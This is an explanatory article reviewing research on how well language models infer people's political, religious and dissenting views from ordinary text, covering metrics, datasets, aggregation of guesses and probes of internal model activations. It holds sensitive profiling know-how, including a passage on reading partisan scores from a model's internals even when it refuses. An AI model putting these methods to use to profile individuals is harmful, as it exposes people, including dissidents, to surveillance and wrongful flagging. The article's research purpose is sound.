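# How accurately AI infers political beliefs from text, and how that ability is misused

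## What does it mean to infer a belief from text?

Belief inference means guessing a person's political, religious or dissenting views from text that may not state them. Researchers began to automate it around 2010, with statistical programs that learned from social media accounts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do it from a short written instruction. The results are useful to political campaigns, advertisers, social scientists, and governments that want to know who opposes them.

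In an invented comment on a car forum, someone who has driven an electric car for two years complains that its range drops in cold weather and plans to test-drive a Rivian, an American electric truck, before a ski trip. The comment isn't about politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave language models this sort of text from Reddit, a site with thousands of topical forums, and asked them to infer whether the writer aligned more with the Republican Party or the Democratic Party. The models had to answer with one of the two parties and a whole number from 1 to 5 for confidence.

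For the car comment, the reply might be "Democratic", with a confidence of 2. That guess would have some basis, since Democrats disproportionately used the words "EV" and "Rivian" in the Reddit comments about cars that Lee and colleagues collected, but it could easily be wrong about this particular driver.

What a model infers depends heavily on which answers its instructions allow. Lee and colleagues' instructions don't offer "neither" or "cannot tell" as answers, so a Libertarian, a Canadian and someone who has never voted would each be labelled a Democrat or a Republican. *GraphProfiler* (2026), a paper on inferring personal attributes from a user's texts, tells the model to output "Unknown" where the texts do not support an inference and not to guess from stereotypes. Under those instructions, the car comment would probably yield no party. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against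 Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), which tests a defence against such inference, casts the model as an expert investigator and demands its top three guesses about a Reddit user. An error rate measured under one of these sets of instructions therefore does not carry over to the others.

### Stance, ideology, alignment and belief

Several different things go by the name of "detecting political views", and a system can be good at one and poor at the next.

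Stance is a position towards a particular target, such as a politician or a policy. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) defines it as how an individual would answer a proposition, and distinguishes it from mood. For example, a tweet that celebrates Donald Trump leaving the White House has a cheerful tone but a hostile stance towards him. *A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (2021) lists the usual labels as favour, against and neither.

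Ideology is broader. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) describes it as a stable system of ideas that a group shares, with no single target. It can influence a text that takes no explicit position. In the United States, the phrase "illegal aliens" is characteristic of conservative discourse, whatever the sentence around it asserts, and wording such as "mistakes were made" can shift blame without overt judgement.

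Both of these describe a text, whereas political alignment is which of the main parties or camps a person sides with. A text may not reflect its writer's alignment, since a paid speechwriter can write conservative speeches and vote Democratic. A person's stance doesn't establish their alignment either. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) gives the example of someone who thinks that Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president in 2012, would be terrible in office. That person need not have favoured Barack Obama.

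Religion and dissent are also facts about a person, but they do not correspond to party. A devout Catholic may vote for either side. Dissent means opposition to a government or its official doctrine, and the government defines what counts, so the same joke about a president can be dissent in one country but not in another. A system's accuracy in telling Democrats from Republicans therefore does not show that it can identify religious believers or dissidents.

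### Stated and unstated views

Someone who writes "I'm voting for Biden" has stated a view, and a program can record it without inferring anything. Burnham limits stance detection to identifying what a document expresses, so his definition excludes predicting party affiliation from documents about something else. Belief inference includes such predictions.

The two are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. Burnham gives the example of "come and take it", a phrase that expresses support for gun ownership among American conservatives, although it doesn't mention guns. Only a reader who knows the slogan will recognize it as a statement of that view. When a language model seems to infer beliefs from apparently neutral text, it may often be reading statements in this way, using associations that most people have never learned.

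Leaving a trait out of a text only partly hides it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI assistants that answer messages on a user's behalf. The researchers planted records in the assistant's memory that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as an illness, money trouble, Judaism or Islam. The assistant then handled a routine request, such as a hotel booking, and a separate model read only the reply and guessed the attribute. When told to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol never named the attribute or a synonym. The guessing model still had the attribute among its top three guesses for at least one of five replies in 25.2% of cases, after subtracting the rate for replies written without the planted records. For example, a request for a low-sodium meal suggested high blood pressure. The figure pools health, money and religion, and the texts came from an assistant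 rather than the person concerned, so it does not estimate how often a stranger could guess a writer's faith.

### Where the right answers come from

Researchers score a guess by comparing it with the ground truth, the label they accept as the person's real view. They have four main ways of getting this label.

The simplest way to get labels is to use people who declare their own politics. Lee and colleagues took 3,511 users of Debate.org, a debating site, who had given their party on their profiles. Such labels are probably accurate, but the people who supply them are unlikely to be typical. By one estimate, fewer than 5% of users state a political preference online, and Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) warn in *Beyond Binary Labels* that those who do are very likely to be activists.

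Reddit profiles don't list a party, so for Reddit users Lee and colleagues relied on membership of a partisan forum. They sampled 1,000 users each from r/Conservative and r/democrats, keeping only people whose comments had won more approval than disapproval from fellow members. To check the labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments and guessed each writer's side. Their individual guesses matched the forum label 85% of the time, and their majority vote matched it 92% of the time. This only partly supports the labels, because the comments came from the two partisan forums, where partisanship is probably easy to see, and the check could not show whether members vote the way their forum leans.

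In a survey, researchers ask people about their politics directly. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues paid 3,938 Americans to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal and give their Twitter names. Of the four methods, only surveys reliably include moderates, but they depend on volunteers and honest answers. They also still leave some people out. The researchers dropped 399 people who chose "apathetic" or "other", which don't fit on the scale, and any guess that assigns these people to one of two parties is bound to be wrong.

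Finally, human annotators can read a person's posts and judge their politics. *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013) used this method for users who never declared a party. Five paid online workers looked at up to ten political tweets from each user, and the user entered the dataset if at least three workers agreed on a party. These labels record what readers think of the writer, so if the readers and the program share a stereotype, the program's guess can be scored as correct even when it is wrong about the writer.

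Annotators disagree more often when the text is less explicit. When Burnham compared human coders' judgements of whether documents supported or opposed Trump, the coders conflicted on 19.5% of documents that named him and 34.0% of those that did not. In one widely used dataset, one tweet cheering on the television network Univision was labelled "against" Trump and another "neutral", apparently because only some labellers knew that Trump and the network had quarrelled.

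### How to score a guess

Suppose that a program searches 100 people for some belief, and that 20 of them really hold it.

| | Hold the belief | Do not hold it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags them | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Program does not flag them | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all 100 people whom the program gets right: 14 plus 64, or 78%. Sensitivity is the share of believers it finds, 14 of 20, or 70%. Specificity is the share of non-believers it correctly leaves alone, 64 of 80, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of non-believers it wrongly flags, 16 of 80, or 20%, and it always equals 100% minus the specificity. (The share of flagged people who really hold the belief, here 14 of 30, is the positive predictive value.)

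Accuracy alone can mislead, because a program that flagged nobody would be right about 80 of the 100 people, more than the program in the table, without finding a single believer. Researchers use the F1 score partly to avoid this. The F1 score for a class is twice the number of people correctly placed in it, divided by that doubled number plus the number of errors of both kinds. In the table, this gives 28 / (28 + 16 + 6), or 0.56, for believers and 128 / (128 + 16 + 6), or 0.85, for non-believers. Macro F1 is the average of the two, about 0.71, so it counts the small class as heavily as the large one. The program that flags nobody scores 0 on believers and 0.89 on non-believers, for a macro F1 of 0.44. With two classes of equal size, random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 0.5.

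Macro F1 combines two kinds of error, missing people who hold a belief and wrongly flagging people who don't, so two systems with the same score can differ greatly in how many people they wrongly flag. This hardly matters in a study of two parties, because a Republican mistaken for a Democrat counts as both a missed Republican and a wrongly flagged Democrat. In a search for dissidents, however, the two errors affect different people, so the false positive rate is needed as well.

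### Before language models

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), the study that made the subject famous, used Facebook likes rather than text. The researchers built a table showing which pages each of 58,466 American volunteers had liked, compressed it to 100 numerical dimensions, and used logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to predict each trait. The labels for politics and religion came from the volunteers' own profiles.

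The headline results were 85% for Democrats against Republicans and 82% for Christians against Muslims. These figures are the area under the curve (AUC), though newspapers and later papers often quote them as accuracy. An AUC of 85% means that, given one randomly chosen Democrat and one randomly chosen Republican, the model has an 85% chance of ranking them the right way round. Random guessing would score 50%. Ranking a pair is easier than labelling one person, so with groups of equal size the share of individuals labelled correctly would normally be lower.

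People were unsettled that the pages that revealed a trait had so little to do with it. Users who liked Hello Kitty were more likely to have Democratic views. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied on weaker signals from popular pages such as Britney Spears. Kosinski and colleagues warned at the time that such predictions could threaten a person's freedom or life, even when they were incorrect.

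Other researchers had trained programs on Twitter accounts and reported accuracies of up to 95% in telling Democrats from Republicans. Cohen and Ruths suspected that these accounts were too easy to classify, because they belonged largely to politicians and people who advertised their party. They tested a standard classifier separately on three groups. It was right for 91% of politicians, 84% of users who declared a party in their profiles, and 68% of users who sometimes mentioned politics but declared no party. Labeling everyone in the last group a Democrat would have been right 60% of the time.

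Even the 68% figure overstates how well the method works, because Cohen and Ruths tested it only on accounts with enough political material for the workers to agree on a label. These were about 3% of the 10,000 ordinary American accounts they started with. Classifiers trained on one group and applied to another also never did better than 72%. Politicians of opposite parties talk about different things in different words, whereas the undeclared Democrats and Republicans shared most of their topics.

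The online workers' labels for the undeclared group may have been unreliable, but Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues found the same pattern in their survey, where people reported their own views. For accounts that followed four well-known politicians from one side and none from the other, their model reached an AUC of 0.891. For survey respondents who called themselves very liberal or very conservative, it fell to 0.785, for plain liberals and conservatives to 0.662, and for moderate liberals and moderate conservatives to 0.581, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. When predicting the exact point on the seven-point scale, their best model was right 27.6% of the time, against 19.6% for always choosing the most common answer. The older methods were therefore weak on most people, who are not activists.

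### What changed with language models

All of these programs had to learn from labelled examples. Someone had to collect accounts whose owners' politics were known, train a classifier on them, and start again for each new topic or population. Burnham puts the minimum at 1,000 to 2,000 labelled samples for each stance. This work was a barrier, especially for traits that people hide.

A language model can infer political beliefs from text without being given labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification. It has already learned associations between words, tastes and political camps during training, so the operator only has to describe the task in a sentence or two. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper, listed the correct inference of private information among the technology's risks, and illegitimate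 surveillance and censorship among its malicious uses. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, reports that only 5.8% of published work addresses the indirect inference of personal attributes.

In 2026, Lee and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, a 2024 model given no examples to learn from, generally outperformed classifiers trained on the same forums used in the test. They ran the same test on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download and run on their own computer.

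An operator no longer needs labels to produce guesses, but still needs them to find out how many of the guesses are wrong. Someone who enters the instruction and a million accounts will get a party and a confidence score for nearly all of them, but will not know the error rate without ground truth for that population.

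## How accurately do language models identify American partisans?

The fullest evidence comes from a March 2026 study by Lee and colleagues. Given a single text by an American partisan, GPT-4o named the right party a little less than two-thirds of the time. When the researchers combined its guesses about everything they had collected from a Reddit user outside political forums, it was right for about four users in five. Those figures describe people who had already shown themselves to be Republicans or Democrats, and there are good reasons to expect lower accuracy for the general public.

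### What the models read

The Debate.org data dates from 2007 to 2018. Members of the site argued for or against a proposition over several rounds. The 3,511 members who had declared a party (1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats) wrote 22,265 arguments. The person who started a debate put it in one of 23 categories, such as Politics, Religion or Music, and Lee and colleagues counted everything outside Politics as a general topic.

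The Reddit material is from 2024. For each user sampled from r/Conservative and r/democrats, the researchers collected up to 100 recent comments from across the site. They discarded comments in those two forums, which would have revealed the user's party, and combined each user's remaining comments by forum. One "text" is therefore all the collected comments a person made in a single forum, such as one about gardening. That left 45,960 texts by 993 Republicans and 999 Democrats. GPT-4o then sorted the forums into the same 23 categories based on their descriptions.

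GPT-4o nearly always returned a party and a confidence rating in the required format when given only the instruction. Llama-3.1-8B often failed to, so the researchers added two worked examples to its prompt. One labelled a sentence in favour of universal healthcare "Democratic", and the other labelled a sentence in favour of lower business taxes "Republican".

### Guessing from one text

On single texts, GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.619 on Debate.org and 0.534 on Reddit, the latter barely better than chance. Macro F1 is usually close to accuracy when two classes are this similar in size, so GPT-4o classified roughly 62 to 65 of every 100 texts correctly.

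These averages combine political texts with texts on general topics. GPT-4o scored 0.711 on political texts from Debate.org and 0.776 on those from Reddit, compared with 0.619 and 0.606 on general topics.

GPT-4o's guesses were more accurate when it rated its confidence higher. Guesses with the lowest rating scored around 0.5, too low to be useful, while those with the highest scored above 0.8. GPT-4o gave few Reddit texts a high rating, probably because people write more casually there than in a formal debate. An operator who doesn't need a guess for every text can therefore keep only the high-confidence ones, a minority that are usually right.

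### Combining guesses about one person

Most people who write online leave more than one text, and Lee and colleagues tried three ways of turning several guesses into one.

A majority vote picks the party the model guessed more often for a person, ignoring confidence. The confidence-weighted average codes Democratic guesses as 0 and Republican guesses as 1, averages them weighted by confidence, and rounds the result to 0 or 1. The maximum-confidence method takes a majority vote among only the texts that received the highest confidence rating for that person.

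Suppose someone has posted in five forums. For three of them, perhaps about fishing, trucks and home repair, the model guesses Republican with confidence 2, 2 and 1. For the other two, where the person complained about a hospital bill and an abortion ruling, it guesses Democratic with confidence 5 and 4. A majority vote gives Republican, three to two. The weighted average, with Republican counted as 1 and Democratic as 0, is (2 + 2 + 1)/14, or about 0.36, which rounds to 0 and gives Democratic. The maximum-confidence method uses only the text rated 5 and also gives Democratic.

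Using confidence improved the scores. The maximum-confidence method scored highest in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, site and type of text, and the weighted average was usually close behind. The table gives GPT-4o's macro F1 scores. Every row about whole users uses the maximum-confidence method.

| What GPT-4o judged | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text, all topics | 0.647 | 0.624 |
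| One text, general topics | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| Whole user, general topics | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| Whole user, general topics, stricter filter | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| Whole user, political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

The gain is larger on Reddit, where the researchers had more texts per user to choose from. Reddit users had about 21 general texts each, of which the method kept 2.4 on average. Debate.org users had about five, of which it kept 1.6. The method can therefore base its guess about a person on two or three posts, and years of less revealing posts do little to change it.

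The study's most striking figure, 0.799, should be read with caution because the "general" topics on Reddit included some political talk. GPT-4o categorized whole forums by their descriptions, so r/MarchAgainstNazis counted as Society, r/climateskeptics as Science and r/JoeRogan as Entertainment. Because political talk could slip through, Lee and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognize political texts, used it to remove them from the general topics for half of the users, and scored those users again. GPT-4o's result on Reddit fell to 0.722. The classifier had a macro F1 of only 0.673 at telling political Reddit texts from others, so it presumably missed some. For writing free of politics, 0.72 is therefore probably a high estimate.

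In the filtered Reddit test, majority voting raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.578 for a text to 0.613 for a user. If 21 guesses were each right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 83% of the time, so the errors are evidently not independent. A Republican whose comments about gardening read like a Democrat's may well sound like one when talking about music too. A model that guesses the same party whenever a text holds no clue will also repeat its mistakes about the same person.

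Confidence ratings get around the second problem by discarding the texts without clues. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, was nearly useless on single texts. In the filtered Reddit test, its majority votes scored 0.502, the same as chance. The maximum-confidence method, which keeps only the model's surest answers, raised the score to 0.745 using the same guesses, slightly above the 0.722 of GPT-4o, a flagship commercial model.

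### Trained classifiers and human readers

For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained ten conventional classifiers. Each applied a standard algorithm, such as logistic regression, to either a text's weighted word counts or its embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning. The researchers trained each classifier on 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 20%, repeating this five times with a different fifth held back each time. They tested the language models on the same held-back texts without training them on the rest.

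GPT-4o's advantage over the best classifier was small on single texts about general topics. It scored 0.619 against 0.612 on Debate.org, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 0.606 against 0.579 on Reddit. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.520 on the same Reddit texts, below the best classifier.

The Debate.org classifiers' scores may be inflated, because the researchers appear to have split texts rather than people between training and testing. A classifier could learn a prolific debater's pet phrases in training and then be tested on the same debater. Concerned about these very active users, Lee and colleagues reran the comparison with at most ten texts from each user. The best classifier from the first round fell from 0.612 to 0.577, while GPT-4o rose slightly to 0.628.

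The gap is wider when predictions from each user's texts are combined. On general Reddit texts, the best classifier scored 0.619, whereas GPT-4o scored 0.642 by majority vote and 0.693 by the confidence-weighted average. Both GPT-4o figures are well below 0.799, probably because each held-back fifth of the data contained only a few texts per person. Most of GPT-4o's lead comes from the confidence ratings. The researchers used only majority votes for the classifiers because, they said, such models produce no confidence scores. But logistic regression produces a probability for each answer, and weighting by it might have narrowed the gap.

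The best argument for using language models is convenience, because the classifiers needed tens of thousands of labelled texts from the same site to nearly match the models' accuracy.

Lee and colleagues did not test whether a model does better than an attentive person at guessing party from everyday remarks. The five researchers who matched the forum labels 85% of the time were reading comments from the two partisan forums, which the models never saw. People reading remarks about cars or cooking might have done much worse than 85%, or might have matched GPT-4o.

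### Which topics give a party away

Political texts were the most revealing. On Debate.org, GPT-4o's user-level score was 0.750 from texts in the Politics category, 0.742 from Religion, 0.698 from Science and 0.687 from Health. Texts about sports, music, fashion and films revealed much less.

The Religion figure shows how accurately the model chose between Republican and Democratic when the subject of the debate was religion. On Reddit, the same category includes r/atheism, r/Christianity and r/exmormon, where members know a good deal about one another's faith, but no guesses about faith were scored. There is separate evidence on how well models infer faith.

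The ranking of topics was fairly stable across models and sites. Categories that were easy for GPT-4o were mostly easy for Llama-3.1-8B too, with a correlation of 0.76 on Debate.org and 0.84 on Reddit (1 would mean that the scores rose and fell in perfect step). GPT-4o's category scores on the two sites had a correlation of 0.67. The main exception was entertainment, which revealed more about partisanship on Reddit. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because the Reddit comments are newer and tastes have become more political.

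To explain the ranking, the researchers measured how close each category is to politics in two ways. First, they compared language by turning the texts in each category into embeddings, averaging them, and comparing each average with the one for Politics. On Debate.org, partisanship tended to be easier to infer from categories closer to Politics, with a correlation of 0.57. Second, they measured the overlap in users by dividing the number active in both a category and Politics by the number active in either. This overlap correlated with the scores at 0.63.

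The two measures rise and fall together, since people who argue about politics also use its vocabulary when they discuss other subjects. With only 22 categories to compare, the measures are hard to separate. If the overlap of people matters much, part of the apparent signal in "science" or "health" comes from politically engaged people who happen to be discussing those subjects. Someone who avoids politics altogether would then be harder to classify than these scores suggest.

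### The words that carry the signal

Lee and colleagues also looked for words associated with confident guesses. For each word, they averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts in a category that contained it. The average was low for "penny", "foods" and "car". It was high for "tax", "abortion" and "climate", and for some words with no formal connection to politics, including "Tesla" in the car forums, "boomer" in entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in music. GPT-4o was also more often right about texts that contained high-confidence words.

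They then checked which side used each word more. Let *p*(R) be a word's share of all the words that Republicans wrote, and *p*(D) its share of all the words that Democrats wrote. The partisan ratio is

*f* = *p*(R) / (*p*(R) + *p*(D)),

so a word that only Republicans use gets 1, a word that only Democrats use gets 0, and one that both use equally gets 0.5. If a word made up 3 in every 10,000 words by Republicans and 1 in every 10,000 by Democrats, its ratio would be 0.75.

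Some of the high-confidence words had lopsided ratios. For example, Democrats in the music forums were much more likely to mention Taylor Swift. Others, such as "abortion" in health debates and "minimum wage" in economics debates, had ratios near 0.5. The frequency of those words alone doesn't indicate a writer's party, so GPT-4o must have relied on the surrounding text. A person who brings up the minimum wage in an economics debate has usually taken a side on it. In such cases the model is inferring party from a stated opinion, which is less surprising than inferring it from a taste in cars.

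The word averages are only correlations. For example, "Tesla" may score high because texts that mention the car also tend to mention Elon Musk. The signals can also become outdated quickly, so a list drawn from comments written shortly before the 2024 election may already be misleading in places.

Two papers examine partisan signals inside a model. Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of the two models in Lee's study, processes text through 32 layers, each of which represents the text as a list of 4,096 numbers. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to identify each author's party from these numbers alone. The probe's learned weights define a direction in the model's internal space. Multiplying a text's numbers by the corresponding weights and adding the products gives a partisan score, which is positive for text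 that leans Republican and negative for text that leans Democratic.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) reports that such a probe separated the parties with an AUC of 0.935, and that the partisan signal formed between the fifth and thirteenth layers. So the model had learned what Republicans and Democrats sound like before anyone asked it to classify a tweet. Anyone who has downloaded the model could train a probe and read the score directly, even if the model refuses to answer when asked. The figure shouldn't be compared with Lee's scores because it is an AUC and the tweets are by politicians.

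### Who was missing from the test

Every user in Lee's study had openly signalled a side, and the researchers say their results may not carry over to people who signal their politics less. Other datasets have the same weakness. *PolitiSky24* (2025), which covers American users of the social network Bluesky, chose its validation users by the hashtags they used, and warns that such people may hold clearer or more extreme views than others on the site.

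Nobody knows how much this inflates language models' scores, because Lee's test has not been run on a representative sample. The older survey work is not encouraging, since its programs could barely tell moderate liberals from moderate conservatives. Language models should do better than those programs, but moderates leave fewer clues in what they write, which limits how accurate any model can be.

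A model that must choose between two parties will also mislabel everyone who sides with neither. Lee's test doesn't measure this error because it includes no such people. If 70 of 100 users side with a party and 30 with neither, a model that is right about 80% of the partisans will label 56 people correctly. It will get all 30 of the others wrong, so its accuracy over the whole group is 56%.

A prompt can easily offer a model more answers. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026), the prompt for guessing an author's ideology allows "liberal", "conservative", "centrist" and "not evident", with "not evident" reserved for cases where no option is most likely. But models may not use the extra answers well. *PoSSUM* (2025), which used language models to estimate how X users would vote, underestimated support for third parties and found that the models relied on stereotypes.

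The models may have seen some of the Debate.org debates, or even the user profiles, during training, since their makers don't fully disclose the training data. The site's pages were public for years, and a research version of the dataset, with users' declared parties, was available for download before either model existed. Prior exposure is less of a concern for the Reddit comments, which were written later. Whole-user scores on general topics were also higher on Reddit, so prior exposure can't explain the main result.

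### Newer models

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, and the models on sale in late 2026 are far more capable at most things. Published studies of newer models test related abilities under different conditions, so their results cannot simply replace Lee's scores.

The most realistic test had only 38 participants. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had American college students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one. The students averaged 90 queries each, mostly about things like writing, coursework, travel and health. Ten of them called themselves moderates. The researchers then gave each student's conversation to two models released in 2025 and asked for a short paragraph guessing the student's views on American politics. When the students rated the paragraphs, 71% found GPT-4.1 Mini's at least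 somewhat accurate, and 45% said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's.

That is a useful correction to Lee's study, since these people weren't chosen for their activism and the models could decline to guess. Both models declined much more often on politics than on personality, presumably because the conversations revealed less about the students' politics. But many students might rate a vague description "somewhat accurate" if it said they cared about fairness and worried about the cost of living, and the study had no control in which students rated a description of somebody else.

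Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested six systems current in mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. Scripted users chatted about a subject such as abortion or climate change, gave their opinion on it, and later asked the system to place them on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal). The abortion and climate change scripts each came in five versions, from strongly on one side to strongly on the other. Every system put the five versions in the right order, and each step from one version to the next moved the placement by between 0.5 and 2.5 points.

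The systems were therefore willing to profile a user on request, and they readily inferred an overall ideology from an opinion on one issue. The users had stated that opinion outright, though, which made the task easier. The users were also fictional, so no one could check the placements against a real person's wider politics. Such placements can be wrong, since many real opponents of abortion hold left-wing views on taxes.

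A newer model can be less accurate than an older one. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) compared GPT-4o with o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, on the X accounts of 1,384 survey participants. GPT-4o was significantly more accurate about political orientation, and o3 was right less than half the time.

Confidence weighting may not carry over to newer models either. It works only if a model assigns lower probabilities to answers that are more likely to be wrong, a property that researchers call calibration. When a well-calibrated model assigns answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) measured calibration for several models on political science tasks. When they asked GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, which of two European parties was further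 to the right, 74% of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, the share was 16%.

If a model is almost certain of everything, its confidence can't separate good guesses from bad ones, and a weighted average gives the same answer as a majority vote. Lee's team asked the model to rate its confidence, whereas Denney and DiGiuseppe used the probabilities that the model assigned to its possible replies. Earlier research that they cite found that stated confidence is often better calibrated. It is an open question whether a 2026 model's ratings would sort its guesses about partisans as well as GPT-4o's did.

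My guess is that current models do somewhat better than GPT-4o on the same texts, mainly by catching allusions that it missed, but that the improvement is modest because many texts contain very few clues to the writer's politics. Rerunning Lee's test would settle the question.

### Scoring the ideology of a text

A larger body of work uses language models to score the ideology of a text rather than that of its author. The two tasks are easy to confuse because the prompts look alike and both produce the answer "liberal" or "conservative". But when a model scores a text, the correct answer is based on how a group of readers judged its words.

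In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025) had GPT-4o sort American news articles and YouTube videos into liberal, neutral and conservative. They call the ideology of users a separate problem. Given only titles and no examples, GPT-4o correctly classified 64% of the videos, 69% of articles from a dataset by the media-rating company Ad Fontes and 50% of articles from one by AllSides, a similar company. With three classes of equal size, random guessing would be right 33% of the time. A few labelled examples of each class improved the model's accuracy.

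The labels in these datasets estimate the slant of articles and videos, not what the journalists believe. At Ad Fontes, at least three raters from across the political spectrum score each article from −42 to +42, and Haroon and colleagues treated everything between −14 and +14 as neutral. For the videos, an earlier project had estimated slant from the politics of the Twitter users who shared them. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), which uses 9,830 AllSides labels as its ground truth, reports that in-house experts at AllSides review articles over several rounds until they reach a consensus.

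Whoever writes the instructions also decides what counts as ideology. For scoring American news, *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) divides political leaning into economic policy, social and cultural values, government authority, equality between groups, and open support for or criticism of politicians. An article can lean left on economic policy and right on government authority, and a single score then depends on how the model weighs the two.

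Researchers often want a finer measure than three classes, and they commonly get one in two ways. In the "ask-and-average" method of the political scientists Le Mens and Gallego, a model rates each sentence of a document and the researcher averages the ratings. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, reports that scores from this method match expert surveys and measures based on legislators' votes.

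The other way is to use the model's probabilities. In *How to train your stochastic parrot*, Ornstein, Blasingame and Truscott (2025) did this with 945 tweets about Supreme Court decisions, scoring each by the probability that GPT-3 or GPT-4 gave to "positive" minus the probability it gave to "negative". One tweet read "Way to go SCOTUS! You really celebrated PRIDE Month." It was sarcastic, because the Court had just ruled for a baker who refused to make a wedding cake for a same-sex couple, and the researchers supplied that background in the prompt. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the judgement of three human readers, compared with 0.66 for an older model built to measure the sentiment of tweets.

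These results are better than those for guessing a person's party because the task is easier. A reader who understands the sarcasm knows what the tweet expresses. Inferring whether its author votes Democratic is harder because some Republicans were unhappy with that ruling too.

Models can also score well on political texts by using information from outside the text. When Haroon and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the name of the outlet that published each AllSides article, its accuracy rose from 50% to 88%. It fell to 74% when they added the article's title back. The model's answers were evidently based on the outlet's reputation, and many of the labels seem to have been based on it too.

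Names can also reveal a person's party. *C-QUERI* (2025) tested whether a classifier could tell if a Republican or a Democrat had asked each question in a dataset from US congressional hearings. It was right 59% of the time, a little better than always choosing the more common party. Accuracy rose to 92% when the researchers left the speakers' names in the text.

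## How well does inference work for religion, dissent and other countries' politics?

Almost all of these scores come from one country with two large parties, and there is much less evidence beyond it. Language models can usually identify which of two parties a politician from another country belongs to. The usable accuracy figures for religion are unimpressive and predate today's models. Nobody seems to have published an accuracy figure for dissent that deserves much trust, mainly because reliable labels are hard to get.

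### Parties in other countries

Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, ran the widest comparison, across 11 countries. GPT-4 received single Twitter messages that members of parliament had posted in the two months before an election. The prompt, always in English, gave the country and dates, said the writer was a politician, and asked for an educated guess at which of the country's two largest parties the writer belonged to. The sample included 250 messages from each party in most countries, but only 100 in Sweden, New Zealand and Poland, where too few messages met Törnberg's conditions, which excluded replies, links and anything under 100 characters.

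GPT-4 was right about 93.4% of the American messages. Three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields averaged 83% on the same messages, and their majority vote reached 86%. Two of the three experts and eight of ten online workers attributed a Republican's message about Down Syndrome Awareness Month to a Democrat. GPT-4 answered Republican and, when asked why, linked the subject to opposition to abortion. Törnberg warns that such explanations may be rationalisations after the fact.

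Guessing an American politician's party from a tweet takes a good deal of knowledge about the country's politics, and GPT-4 was less accurate in the other ten countries studied. English dominates its training data, but language doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, since GPT-4 did better in Turkey and Poland than in the United Kingdom. Törnberg attributes the lower accuracy to multi-party systems, where parties often sound alike. Accuracy was lowest in Sweden, where politicians tend to use Twitter for personal matters.

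GPT-4 also outscored two trained classifiers in every country, though not always by a statistically significant margin. One of them was an English-language version of BERT, a small Google language model from 2018, so beating it in Turkish or Polish is a modest achievement.

All 11 tests offered a choice of two parties, but Sweden's parliament, for example, has eight, and accuracy drops when the list gets longer. Fagni and Cresci (2022), in *Fine-Grained Prediction of Political Leaning on Social Media with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, sorted Italian Twitter users by what they wrote, using a method that needed no labelled examples. Their score was 0.772 when the options were Italy's three political blocs and 0.426 when they were eight parties. (The measure is micro F1, which equals plain accuracy when every user gets exactly one label.)

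In *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026) trained 13 models to recognise Germany's six main parties. The training data included speeches in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, whose stenographers record which parties applaud or heckle, and the parties' positions from Wahl-O-Mat, an official online voting guide. The researchers then tested the best models on 535,200 political tweets by 597 members of parliament, divided equally among the parties. The models were right about 50% to 65% of short tweets, over 80% of those with at least 50 words, and up to 86.4% of those with 100 words or more. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. A standard post on X holds 280 characters, roughly 40 German words, so the 50% to 65% range is the better guide to ordinary posts.

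One example sentence calls for a family policy that gives people freedom of choice, with good daycare, all-day schools and flexible working. One model gave it a score of 0.45 for the liberal FDP, 0.28 for the Greens, 0.27 for the Social Democrats and 0.001 for the far-right AfD. The model could confidently rule out the AfD, but any of the other three parties might have written the sentence.

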